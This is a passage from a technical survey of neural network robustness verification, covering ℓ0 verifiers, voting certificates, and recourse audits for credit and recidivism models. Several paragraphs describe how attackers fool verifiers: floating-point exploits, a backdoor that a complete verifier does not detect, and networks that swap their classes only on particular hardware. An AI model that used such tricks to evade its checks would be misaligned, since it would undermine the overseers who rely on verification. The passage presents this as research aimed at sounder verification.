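The earlier example with weights (2, −3, 7) and starting input (−0.3, 0, 0.65) shows why this fails. Each input value can range from −1 to 1, and at most two of them can be changed.

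| Set | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | −10.6 | 9.55 |
| Whole box | −12 | 12 |
| Polytope without the box | −19.15 | 9.95 |

A linear function reaches its extremes at corners, so the polytope's tips determine the bounds even though they hold almost no volume. Some of these corners lie far outside the box. At the corner with the lowest score, the entire budget goes to the third number, which moves from 0.65 to −2.65, twice as far as its limit allows. In general, the polytope allows t times the largest contribution, while the hull allows only the sum of the t largest.

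Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the three sets on random blocks of up to 200 pixels for three networks. At every size, bounds from the hull verified at least as many blocks as those from the box, and often more. For t above 4, even the box did better than the polytope.

Better bounds let CoVerD use larger blocks, so it needs fewer of them. On its hardest benchmarks, CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast with the hull as without it, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Using the hull sometimes made it slower, but only on problems that both versions finished within minutes.

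### FocusBranch

Calzone and CoVerD always specify a block that contains all the edited pixels, while *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) allows some of them to lie anywhere in the image. Its verifier divides the ℓ0 ball into nodes. Each node has a set S of pixels and a level l, and represents all edits that change at most t − l pixels outside S, where t is the maximum number of pixels an edit can change. Any edit in the node that changes t pixels must therefore change at least l pixels in S.

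Suppose t = 5, S contains a single pixel and l = 1. The node includes every edit that changes this pixel and up to four others. If FocusBranch can prove the node safe, that proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. The 784 nodes of this kind cover the whole ball for an MNIST image.

To bound a linear function over a node, FocusBranch adds the l largest contributions from S to the t − l largest contributions from all the remaining pixels. Suppose t = 3 and five pixels can lower the margin by 9, 8, 7, 2 and 1. Over the whole ball, the margin can fall by 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. If S consists of the last two pixels and l = 2, the margin can fall by only 2 + 1 + 9 = 12. A starting margin of 20 would be enough for a proof over this node but not over the whole ball.

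If the bounds are too loose to prove a node, FocusBranch splits it in one of two ways:

- If S has exactly l pixels, each new node adds one more pixel to S and raises the level by one. In an image with eight pixels, the node with S = {1,3} and l = 2 splits into six nodes at level 3, one for each pixel not yet in S.
- If S has more than l pixels, FocusBranch covers S with smaller blocks and keeps the level the same. For example, it can split S = {1,3,7,8} with l = 2 into {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, because every pair from S lies in one of these blocks.

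The first kind of split can save work because a proof for one pixel also covers every larger set that includes it. FocusBranch has to examine the pair {1,3} only if the proofs for pixel 1 and pixel 3 both failed. If the proofs fail for 50 of the 784 pixels, 1,225 pairs remain instead of 306,936.

When S has t pixels and the level is also t, FocusBranch can't split the node further and passes it to an exact solver. In the experiments, 92.6% of the successful proofs never reached this point.

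FocusBranch first samples nodes to choose its starting level. If it starts at level t, it works like CoVerD with the hull bounds. It nearly always started at level t for convolutional networks. Each unit in these networks depends on a small patch of the image, so a few pixels account for most of the possible change in its value. If even one edit can fall anywhere, the bound must cover the case where it hits one of those pixels, so nodes at lower levels have much looser bounds. On most of the fully connected networks, FocusBranch usually started at a lower level.

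### What FocusBranch could prove

Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks, usually on 100 images each, with a limit of 30 minutes per image for all but the largest network. They first excluded images for which attacks or earlier verification runs had found an adversarial example within the budget, since no proof was possible for those. They tested eleven of the networks, nine for MNIST and two for Fashion-MNIST, with budgets of three to six pixels, and these networks had 1,058 correctly classified cases in total.

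| Pixels | Proved safe | Adversarial example known | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 118 | 0 |
| 4 | 839 | 209 | 10 |
| 5 | 641 | 318 | 99 |
| 6 | 367 | 412 | 279 |

At three pixels, the combination of attacks and proofs settled every case. At six, more than a quarter remained open.

Of the 740 cases without a known adversarial example at five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641, CoVerD with the hull bounds proved 375, and the original CoVerD proved 100. The next table shows the results by type of network.

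| Networks | Cases | FocusBranch | CoVerD with hull bounds | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected | 421 | 367 | 179 | 1 |
| Five convolutional | 319 | 274 | 196 | 99 |

Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from processing many nodes at once on graphics processors, which CoVerD cannot do. When Deng and colleagues repeated the harder tests without parallel processing, FocusBranch proved 432 cases and CoVerD with hull bounds proved 352. FocusBranch remained well ahead on fully connected networks, with 292 proofs to 197, but fell slightly behind on convolutional ones, with 140 to 155. The new way of splitting therefore explains much of the gain on fully connected networks, while the gain on convolutional networks comes mainly from parallel processing.

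Giving the entire problem to an exact solver worked less well than FocusBranch. Over the four budgets, the solver proved 1,245 cases on the fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. The solver proved none on the convolutional networks.

The results come from small networks, the largest with 34,688 units. Five of the six fully connected networks had been trained to resist ℓ0 changes, which generally makes proofs easier. FocusBranch proved the largest network robust to edits of up to three pixels on eight of the nine images it classified correctly, with a limit of one hour. The only colour test used ten CIFAR-10 images and also allowed edits of up to three pixels. FocusBranch proved robustness for four of the five images that the network classified correctly and that had no known adversarial example.

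Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, another verification program, out of the comparison because it reported proofs for some images with known adversarial examples. The method behind it is sound, but its code for ℓ0 budgets assumes that every input number lies between 0 and 1. Some of the tested networks take rescaled inputs with other limits. If a number can range from −1 to 2, the program underestimates how much one edit can change the scores, and its proof may be false.

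### Voting on images with most pixels removed

All these verifiers analyse an existing network. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead build a new classifier for which a guarantee is easy to calculate. The classifier makes many copies of an image, keeps k randomly chosen pixels in each and removes the rest. An ordinary network then classifies every copy, and the classifier outputs the most common class.

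The network's input must distinguish a removed pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi store a grey pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s). Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a removed pixel is (0, 0). They train the network on images with pixels removed in the same way.

Suppose an attacker edits t of the n pixels. There are C(n, k) ways to choose which k pixels to keep, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In C(n − t, k) of them, all the kept pixels come from the n − t unedited ones. The chance that a copy contains no edited pixel is therefore

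C(n − t, k) / C(n, k).

Such a copy looks exactly the same whether it comes from the original image or the edited one, so the network gives it the same vote. Only the other copies can vote differently. Their share is

Δ = 1 − C(n − t, k) / C(n, k),

and no class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. If a class has a share p of the votes for the original image and p − Δ is more than one half, that class still wins after any edit of t pixels.

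For an MNIST image with 45 pixels kept, the chance that a copy avoids eight edited pixels is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.622,

so Δ is about 0.378. If 90% of the copies vote for "7", at least 52.2% still do so after any eight-pixel edit, and the answer is certain to stay the same. For nine pixels, Δ is 0.414 and the guaranteed share falls to 48.6%, so the certificate stops at eight.

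These calculations use exact vote shares, but there are far too many possible copies to classify them all. Levine and Feizi estimate the shares from 10,000 random copies and use a lower limit for p that holds with 95% confidence. Using more copies can make the chance of a false certificate as small as desired.

Keeping more pixels makes the votes more accurate but also makes each copy more likely to include an edited pixel. With 100 pixels kept, even a unanimous vote can certify at most five edits, compared with 11 when 45 are kept. The last column of the table shows how many edited pixels the certificates cover for at least half of the test images.

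| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy without edits | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Without the voting scheme, networks of the same design classified 93.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly.

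The true robustness may be greater than the certificates show. When Levine and Feizi attacked the MNIST classifier that keeps 45 pixels, they had to edit a median of 31 pixels to change its answer or make the vote too close to call, though a better attack might need fewer.

### Tighter certificates from the same votes

Requiring a majority can be stricter than necessary when the remaining votes are split among many classes. Suppose 70% of the copies vote for the winner and 5% for the runner-up. An edit can lower the winner's share by at most Δ and raise the runner-up's by at most Δ, so the winner cannot change if the 65-percentage-point gap exceeds 2Δ. When each copy keeps 45 of 784 pixels, this rule certifies the prediction against six edited pixels, while the majority rule certifies it against only three. Levine and Feizi also derive this rule, but warn that it requires estimating the shares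 of all classes at once, and that these estimates become less precise when there are many classes.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a slightly refined version of the runner-up rule gives the best possible certificate from the votes alone. For any larger number of edits, some network would produce the same votes on the original image, but its winning class would tie or lose its lead after the edits.

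They also certify that the correct class stays among the few classes with the most votes. This is easier because several other classes would have to overtake it, and the votes that the edit can change would be split among them. Suppose the correct class has 50% of the votes, five others have 10% each, and Δ is 25%. The correct class could fall to 25% while another rises to 35%, so it could lose first place. To push it out of the top three, three other classes would each need at least 25%. Together they have 30% and can gain at most 25 points, so they would average at most 18.3%.

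For 69.2% of ImageNet test images, the method of Jia and colleagues guaranteed that the correct class stayed in the top three after any five-pixel edit. Converting an earlier ℓ2 certificate gave the same guarantee for only 9.0% of images, because the certificate has to extend to an ℓ2 distance of √15, or about 3.9, to cover five colour pixels.

### Comparing proofs with voting

A proof from FocusBranch applies to the original network, so the network keeps its accuracy and takes no more computation to run. The proof is mathematically certain if the solver and the rest of the program work correctly, but each new image requires a new proof. For five-pixel edits, successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, using four powerful graphics processors.

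A voting certificate applies only to the new classifier, not to the network that casts the votes. Each answer requires thousands of runs of that network, even when nobody needs a certificate. However, the method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks far too large for FocusBranch, such as those for ImageNet.

On MNIST, voting also gave guarantees for more pixels. It certified at least half of the test images against edits of up to eight pixels, while FocusBranch proved between 13 and 55 of 100 images robust to edits of up to six, depending on the network. Voting reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the voting classifier with a median certificate of seven pixels made about three times as many errors on unedited images as an ordinary network.

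## Do results about real numbers hold on a computer?

The proofs for few-pixel edits treat an image as a list of real numbers and a network as an exact formula. But an image file usually allows only 256 values per dimension, so a counterexample may not be a valid image. A processor also rounds the result of almost every operation, so what was proved may be false of the network as it runs on a computer.

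### Valid images and the numbers between them

The pixel levels 0, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1 are all real numbers between 0 and 1, so if no input in a box of real numbers changes the answer, no valid image in that box does either.

However, a counterexample can lie between two levels. Suppose a classifier of a single grey value is wrong only for values between 0.499 and 0.501. The nearest levels are 127/255 ≈ 0.498 and 128/255 ≈ 0.502, so the classifier is right about every image a file can store. A complete verifier would still report 0.5 as a counterexample. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) points out that verifiers that are complete for real numbers are therefore incomplete for image files.

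To save a real-valued image, a program rounds each number to the nearest level. Neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, so rounding changes a number by at most 1/510, or about 0.002. For a CIFAR-10 image, the errors in all 3,072 dimensions can add up to an ℓ2 distance of √3,072/510 ≈ 0.11 and an ℓ1 distance of 3,072/510 ≈ 6.

These figures assume a scale from 0 to 1. Bu and colleagues list networks that rescale level i to i/255 − 0.5, to 2i/255 − 1, or to i minus an average. The largest rounding errors on those scales are 1/510, 1/255 and 1/2.

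### Why rounding undoes some changes and not others

If an attack changes every number in a valid image by less than half a level, rounding restores the original image and therefore the original answer. Suppose the margin is 0.3 and each of 3,072 numbers can lower it by 0.1 per unit of change. Changing every number by 0.001 lowers the margin by 0.307, which is enough to change the answer. But 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, so rounding removes the change when a program saves the image.

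Moving four numbers from one end of their range to the other lowers the same margin by 0.4. Rounding does not change this edit, because 0 and 1 are both levels and the other 3,068 numbers keep their original values. The attack GRS sets every colour value it edits to one end of its range, so its results are valid images without rounding.

A result that relies on changing a few pixels to intermediate values is less certain to hold after rounding, but rounding can change only the edited numbers. Five colour pixels contain 15 numbers, each off by at most 1/510, so the ℓ1 error is at most 15/510, or about 0.03.

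Rounding does not rule out small changes either. In the same example, moving 766 numbers by one full level lowers the margin by just over 0.3, and the result is a valid image.

### How many adversarial examples survive

Bu and colleagues examined 35 methods of finding adversarial examples and found that 34 search among real numbers. They ran 20 published tools with their default settings, rounded the results to valid images and tested them again. For 14 tools, some of the adversarial examples no longer worked after rounding, and for eight of them, more than half failed. The table shows six of the 20 tools, including two complete verifiers, Planet and MIPVerify, whose counterexamples served as attacks.

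| Tool | Images | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Planet | MNIST | 100% | 46% |
| MIPVerify | MNIST | 42% | 0% |
| JSMA | ImageNet | 96% | 96% |
| SafeCV | MNIST | 100% | 100% |

The tools attacked different networks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool probably lost so many successes because, like the FMN attack, they search for the smallest change that works. Wicker and colleagues' tool, SafeCV, sets pixels to their lowest or highest value and lost no successes.

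Based on MNIST images, Carlini and Wagner had expected rounding to do only slight damage. They also proposed a repair that searches the valid images near the rounded one by changing one value at a time.

Choosing a suitable step can avoid the problem. One attack, FGSM, moved each MNIST pixel by 0.3, or 76.5 levels. When Bu and colleagues changed the step to 76 levels, every successful example still worked after conversion to whole levels. But of the 14 affected tools, adjusting the settings removed the problem only for FGSM, and for ten of the others no setting even reduced it.

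Bu and colleagues therefore built an attack that searches whole-number levels directly. It uses only the class probabilities that a network outputs. It tests a sample of valid images within an ℓ∞ budget, learns to distinguish the promising ones from the rest, and narrows the search to the regions where they lie. The attack succeeded almost every time on an MNIST network and an ImageNet network, and every time against the defence that had won a 2017 competition. Rounding is a weak defence because adversarial examples also exist among the valid images.

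Rounding affects how to interpret robust accuracy. If a system reads only image files, a real-valued attack counts as a success only if it still works after rounding. This requirement doesn't apply to a system that accepts the unrounded values directly.

### Arithmetic that depends on the order of operations

Networks commonly compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant decimal digits. Above 16,777,216, this format can no longer represent every whole number, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. A computer that works out

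16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

from left to right gets 0. If it subtracts the large numbers first, it gets the correct answer, 1.

A unit in a network may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor and the software. Some programs speed up convolutional layers with Winograd's method, which replaces the usual multiplications with different operations and produces larger errors.

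Let m be the lowest margin that permitted edits can reach in exact arithmetic, and let E be the largest error in the computed margin. The deployed network will keep its answer if m is greater than E, but a verifier that uses real arithmetic only has to prove that m is greater than 0. This difference rarely matters, because E is usually tiny. But an attacker can look for inputs where m is positive but smaller than E, or design a network in which E is large.

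### Finding inputs at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such inputs. They trained small networks to resist ℓ∞ attacks and checked them with MIPVerify, which passes the problem to a mixed-integer linear programming solver. Their search has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth or less makes the proof fail.
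2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Alter small patches of the resulting image at random, by at most 0.0000002 per value, and keep each alteration that lowers the computed margin. Stop when the margin is negative.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the convolutional layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out.

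| How the computer calculates convolutions | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, standard library method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

Some of the failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time, so a longer search might have found more.

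The darkened images are artificial, and an ordinary photograph is unlikely to be so close to the point where the proof would fail. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports that rounding also allowed adversarial examples within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

Image files make this kind of attack harder. The gap between consecutive pixel levels is almost 20,000 times the largest alteration in step 3, so a file cannot store the altered image. Rounding errors could still change the answer for a valid image with a tiny margin, but an attacker would have far fewer inputs to try.

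Loose bounds also gave some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds underestimate the margin, so it could not prove robustness when the margin was so close to zero.

### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

That protection disappears if the attacker also supplies the network, as could happen when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an outside model. Jia and Rinard built a network with two scores. One is always 0.0000001. The other comes from a ReLU unit that is off for every permitted input in exact arithmetic, although the value fed into the unit reaches zero in the worst case. CROWN proved that the unit stays off and that the answer cannot change. But in all five implementations, rounding errors switched the unit on and pushed its score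 above the other one. The attacker can disguise the tiny scores by multiplying them by ten million in later layers.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited calculation errors in a complete verifier's mixed-integer solver. They constructed networks whose actual robustness was very different from what the verifier computed. They also showed how to add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers, without the verifier detecting it.

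FocusBranch depends on the same type of solver for cases its bounds cannot settle. Deng and colleagues call their soundness theorem "relative" because it assumes that this solver is sound. Proofs that don't use the solver still rely on bounds that a computer calculates with limited precision.

Some verifiers avoid their own errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the exact score always lies between them. Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that this is not enough, because the deployed network does not compute the exact score. For the sum above, a verifier could correctly prove that the result is 1, while a computer that adds from left to right gets 0.

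A network can use such a difference to detect where it is running. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but swap their classes on computers that use a particular precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed, and argue that achieving practical soundness takes far more computation.

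### Possible remedies

Leaving a safety margin, for instance by proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, works only if someone has proved a limit on E. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin, and an attacker who designs the network can magnify the error.

Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove the verifier's errors, but it would probably be slow. Every calculation leading up to the solver would have to be exact too, and the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered exact arithmetic.

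A more practical approach is to calculate limits that allow for every rounding error in the deployed network. A proof based on these limits holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. Switching to Winograd's method or a less precise number format can invalidate it, so Jia and Rinard want verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

They also suggest designing the network so that rounding can remove the errors. If all the values entering a layer are multiples of s₀ and all its weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀ × s₁. If the computer's error is less than half of s₀ × s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact sum, whatever the order of operations. With s₀ = s₁ = 1/16, for example, the multiples are 1/256 apart, so rounding removes any error below 1/512. Such networks allow proofs that are both sound and complete, but there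 is much less research on training them for robustness than on training ordinary networks for it.

Zombori and colleagues propose the simpler defence of changing the network's weights by very small random amounts. This disrupts their own attack, but they expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

### What the verification competition accepts

The annual VNN-COMP competition must decide what counts as a valid counterexample when tools disagree. It describes each problem in VNN-LIB, a shared language that usually gives each input number its own lower and upper limit, so the permitted inputs form a box or a union of boxes.

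A box suits edits to pixels chosen in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of problems for a large ImageNet classifier in which between one and all 150,528 input numbers, selected at random beforehand, may vary. Allowing edits to any five pixels of an MNIST image would take a union of about 2.4 trillion boxes, one for each set of five.

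Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB did not specify whether numbers were real or floating-point. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) introduces a declared type for each input and output, such as 32-bit floating-point or whole numbers. A problem could describe an 8-bit image exactly, as whole numbers from 0 to 255, if the network itself does the rescaling. All the problems in the main part of the 2026 competition had a version in the new language.

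Earlier competitions let a counterexample violate the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two contradictory results could both count as correct. Suppose an input number may not exceed 1, and the network's answer changes only above 1.00005. A proof of robustness is then correct, but a tolerance of 0.0001 also allows a counterexample at 1.0001.

The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of a reference program, ONNX Runtime, and check the outputs that it computes. They had already ignored the outputs that tools reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The result depends on how closely the input and outputs meet the conditions for a counterexample:

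| Input | Outputs in the reference run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | Meet the conditions exactly | Full points, and refutes any rival's proof |
| Within the limits | Miss the conditions by at most 0.0001 | Full points, but refutes no proof |

A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so the second row spares tools a heavy penalty for a small numerical difference. It also prevents a rival's proof from being refuted by a counterexample that works only approximately.

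Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so its outputs may differ from those of the exact network that many verifiers analyse. Using the same software version makes the verdict repeatable, but a counterexample very close to the boundary between two answers may be valid on one computer and invalid on another. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to submit proofs of robustness that others can check, just as tools must already submit checkable counterexamples.

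## What if the dimensions cannot be edited independently?

A VNN-LIB problem usually gives each input number its own limits. This suits pixels better than records about people, where the value in one column often restricts the values in others, and some values can change in only one direction. Editing one dimension at a time may then fail to turn one valid input into another, even though both are within all the limits.

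### Rules that link dimensions

Suppose two numbers record how a budget is shared and must add up to 1. The valid inputs form a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). From (0.3, 0.7), changing only one number breaks the rule, so the reachable set contains only the starting input. Changing both numbers at once, by equal and opposite amounts, can reach every point on the segment.

Categories stored in several dimensions, like the blood group in the earlier example, cause the same problem. Switching from group A to B means changing both a 1 to 0 and a 0 to 1, because either change alone leaves a record with no blood group or with two. A budget of one dimension therefore doesn't allow the blood group to change.

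Describing the input differently can solve both problems. The first share determines the second, so the input needs only one of them. Blood type can be a single feature with the value A, B, AB or O, which one edit can change. A feature here is a column as people understand it, and it may take up several input dimensions, as a colour pixel does.

Other rules are harder to remove. Suppose a record states whether someone has a job and how many hours they work per week, and the hours must be 0 if there is no job. We can change "job, 40 hours" to "no job, 0 hours" by lowering the hours to 0 first. Changing the job first would create an invalid record with no job and 40 hours.

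### Edits that go only one way

A person's age can only increase, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose it. Such rules restrict which edits are possible, not which inputs are valid. For example, ages 41 and 42 are both valid, but an edit can't change 42 to 41.

If each dimension has its own rule of this kind, the reachable set is still a box, but a smaller one. An increase-only dimension has its current value as its lower limit, and a fixed dimension has only one value. The largest-contributions rule still works with the new limits. In the earlier example, the third number started at 0.65 with a weight of 7, and lowering it to −1 reduced the score by 11.55. If that number can only rise, changing it cannot reduce the score.

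*The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) uses the slope of the score to estimate how far an input must move to change the decision, and proves that requiring some features to stay fixed or only increase can increase this estimate but never reduce it. For example, a score that rises by 3 per unit of one feature and by 4 per unit of another rises by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance in the steepest direction, so raising it by 15 takes a distance of 3. If the second feature is fixed, the distance is 5.

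The next table compares the rules with an ordinary box. The second column shows whether the edits on a route to a reachable target can be made in any order.

| Rule | Any order works | Edits are reversible | Every valid input is reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One number can only rise | Yes | No | No |
| No job means 0 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shares must add up to 1 | No valid edits | No valid edits | No |

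### Recourse as a question of reachability

Recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision about them by changing their own features. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, test whether it exists. They describe each permitted change as an action a, a list of the amounts to add to a person's features x. If A(x) is the set of all permitted actions, the reachable set is

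R(x) = {x + a : a belongs to A(x)}.

An action can change several features at once, so it can switch a category or raise a person's age along with the number of years they have held an account. Doing nothing also counts as an action.

In a small example, a lender records whether people have applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both features can only change from no to yes.

| Applied before | 60 or older | Reachable records | Repaid | Did not repay |
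|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 25 | 11 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 25 | 12 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 15 | 27 |

The most accurate classifier approves the first three groups and refuses the last. None of the 42 people in the last group can get approved, because the only record they can reach is the one they already have.

For larger problems, a program lists the reachable set by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. It finds the smallest action that obeys all the rules, adds the resulting record to the list, forbids that action and solves the problem again. The list is complete when no permitted action remains. The program then runs the model on the listed records, with three possible results:

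- Recourse exists if the model approves at least one of them.
- Recourse does not exist if the list is complete and the model refuses every record on it.
- The method abstains if the list is incomplete and the model refuses every record found so far.

A partial list can therefore prove that recourse exists, but never that it doesn't.

The number of reachable records can grow exponentially with the number of features. To limit the work, Kothari and colleagues divide the features into groups so that no rule links features in different groups, then list the possibilities for each group separately. The groups can be edited independently, like the dimensions of a box, even though the features within a group cannot. If three groups have 5, 8 and 20 possibilities, a list of 33 items therefore describes all 800 reachable records.

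The list depends on the rules but not on the model, so an auditor can reuse it for other models. Sometimes the auditor can show that recourse exists without running the model on the list. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and 50 of their records are in the reachable set of someone the lender refused. If the model wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000, it must approve at least one of those 50, so that person has recourse.

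Kothari and colleagues use only rules that apply to everyone. Real people face further obstacles, which can only shrink the set of changes they can reach. Anyone found to have no recourse under the general rules therefore still has none, but someone found to have recourse may be unable to use it. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds constraints specific to each person.

### How many people have no recourse

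Kothari and colleagues measured recourse on three public credit datasets. They tested logistic regression, which uses a linear score, as well as XGBoost and random forests, which both combine many decision trees. The table shows the share of refused applicants who had no recourse.

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
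| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, the XGBoost and random forest models were about equally accurate, so a lender could have left fewer people without recourse while losing little or no accuracy.

On the HELOC dataset, most people who lack recourse lack it because of rules that link features. When Kothari and colleagues required only that values be whole numbers and move in permitted directions, about 99% of the people refused by logistic regression appeared to have recourse. With all the rules enforced, 77.8% did.

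Programs that recommend changes to applicants can make the same mistake. AR handles rules for separate features but not rules that link them. On HELOC, it recommended impossible changes to 41.1% of the people a logistic regression model refused. Another program, DiCE, recommended impossible changes to 42.1% of those an XGBoost model refused. It found no change for a further 42.7%, although about half of these people did have recourse.

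### Which features can change a decision alone

American law requires lenders to give people the main reasons for refusing them credit. Lenders often choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows that the features chosen this way are often ones an applicant cannot usefully change.

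One proposed measure is a responsiveness score for each feature, which is the share of permitted changes to that feature that lead to approval. For example, suppose a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve the application with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. The calculation includes any changes that follow automatically, such as the rise in age when someone holds an account for longer.

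If every feature scores 0, the person may have no recourse, or may need to change several features together. The next table separates these cases for the people each model refused.

| Dataset and model | One feature is enough | Several features needed | No recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.7% | 37.0% | 31.3% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% |
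| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% |

Kothari and colleagues found that 22.3% of the people refused by XGBoost on HELOC had no recourse, compared with 53.1% here. The two studies report identical results for logistic regression and random forests, so they probably used the same rules but trained different XGBoost models. If so, differences in training can more than double the share of people without recourse.

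For the HELOC logistic regression model, 77.3% of SHAP explanations and 92.7% of LIME explanations listed no feature that could change the decision on its own. Leaving out features that nobody can change reduced these figures only to 70.3% and 76.8%.

Telling someone that a feature is responsive can still mislead them if they don't know how far to change it. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved them at 66%, denied them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get approved by changing only their income if they earned at least 581 less, but not if they earned more.

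### Whole groups and continuous features

An audit of the people in a dataset may miss others who have no recourse. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore search for boxes in the input space where a linear classifier will refuse every possible person, whatever changes they can make.

Lawless and colleagues' program, ReVer, proves that nobody in a box has recourse by deriving a contradiction from the rules and the condition for approval. Suppose approval requires two features to add up to at least 4, but the rules cap the first at 1 and the second at 2. Their sum is then at most 3, which contradicts the condition. Lawless and colleagues prove that for many common rules, including those for categories, ReVer can ignore the requirement that values be whole numbers without changing the result. ReVer took less than five seconds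 on average.

One study divided the HELOC dataset into 155 groups by features that people cannot change. For 37.4% of these groups, an audit of the people in the training data wrongly indicated that everyone in the group had recourse. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the same error occurred for 12.0% of 715 groups.

Lawless and colleagues also tested a published formula for rating Pennsylvania offenders' risk of reoffending. They kept age and sex fixed but allowed everything in the criminal record to change. ReVer found two groups that could never receive a low-risk rating. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a prediction that every man under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record.

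Listing every reachable record is impossible if a feature can take any value in a range. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues instead sample permitted changes at random and test whether each one alters the model's answer. If none of 299 independent samples leads to approval, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of permitted changes would. This does not prove that recourse is absent, because a person who knows exactly what to change may still succeed.

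The method was applied to records of 29,400 defendants from New York State. The permitted changes included clearing a person's history of arrests and convictions. For 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, the test still found that fewer than 1% of permitted changes would alter the prediction. Most of these cases disappeared when the age at release or the record of drug abuse was allowed to change, which suggests that the model relied on these features more than on criminal history.

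Some recent guarantees still apply only when features can change independently. *CERBO* (2026), which certifies recourse for models built from decision trees, requires a separate set of permitted values for each feature. Its guarantees do not cover categories stored in several dimensions, or changes to one feature that cause changes in another. It also warns that an action that reverses a decision may not improve the outcome the model predicts. For example, someone might obtain a loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

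### Attacks on tables

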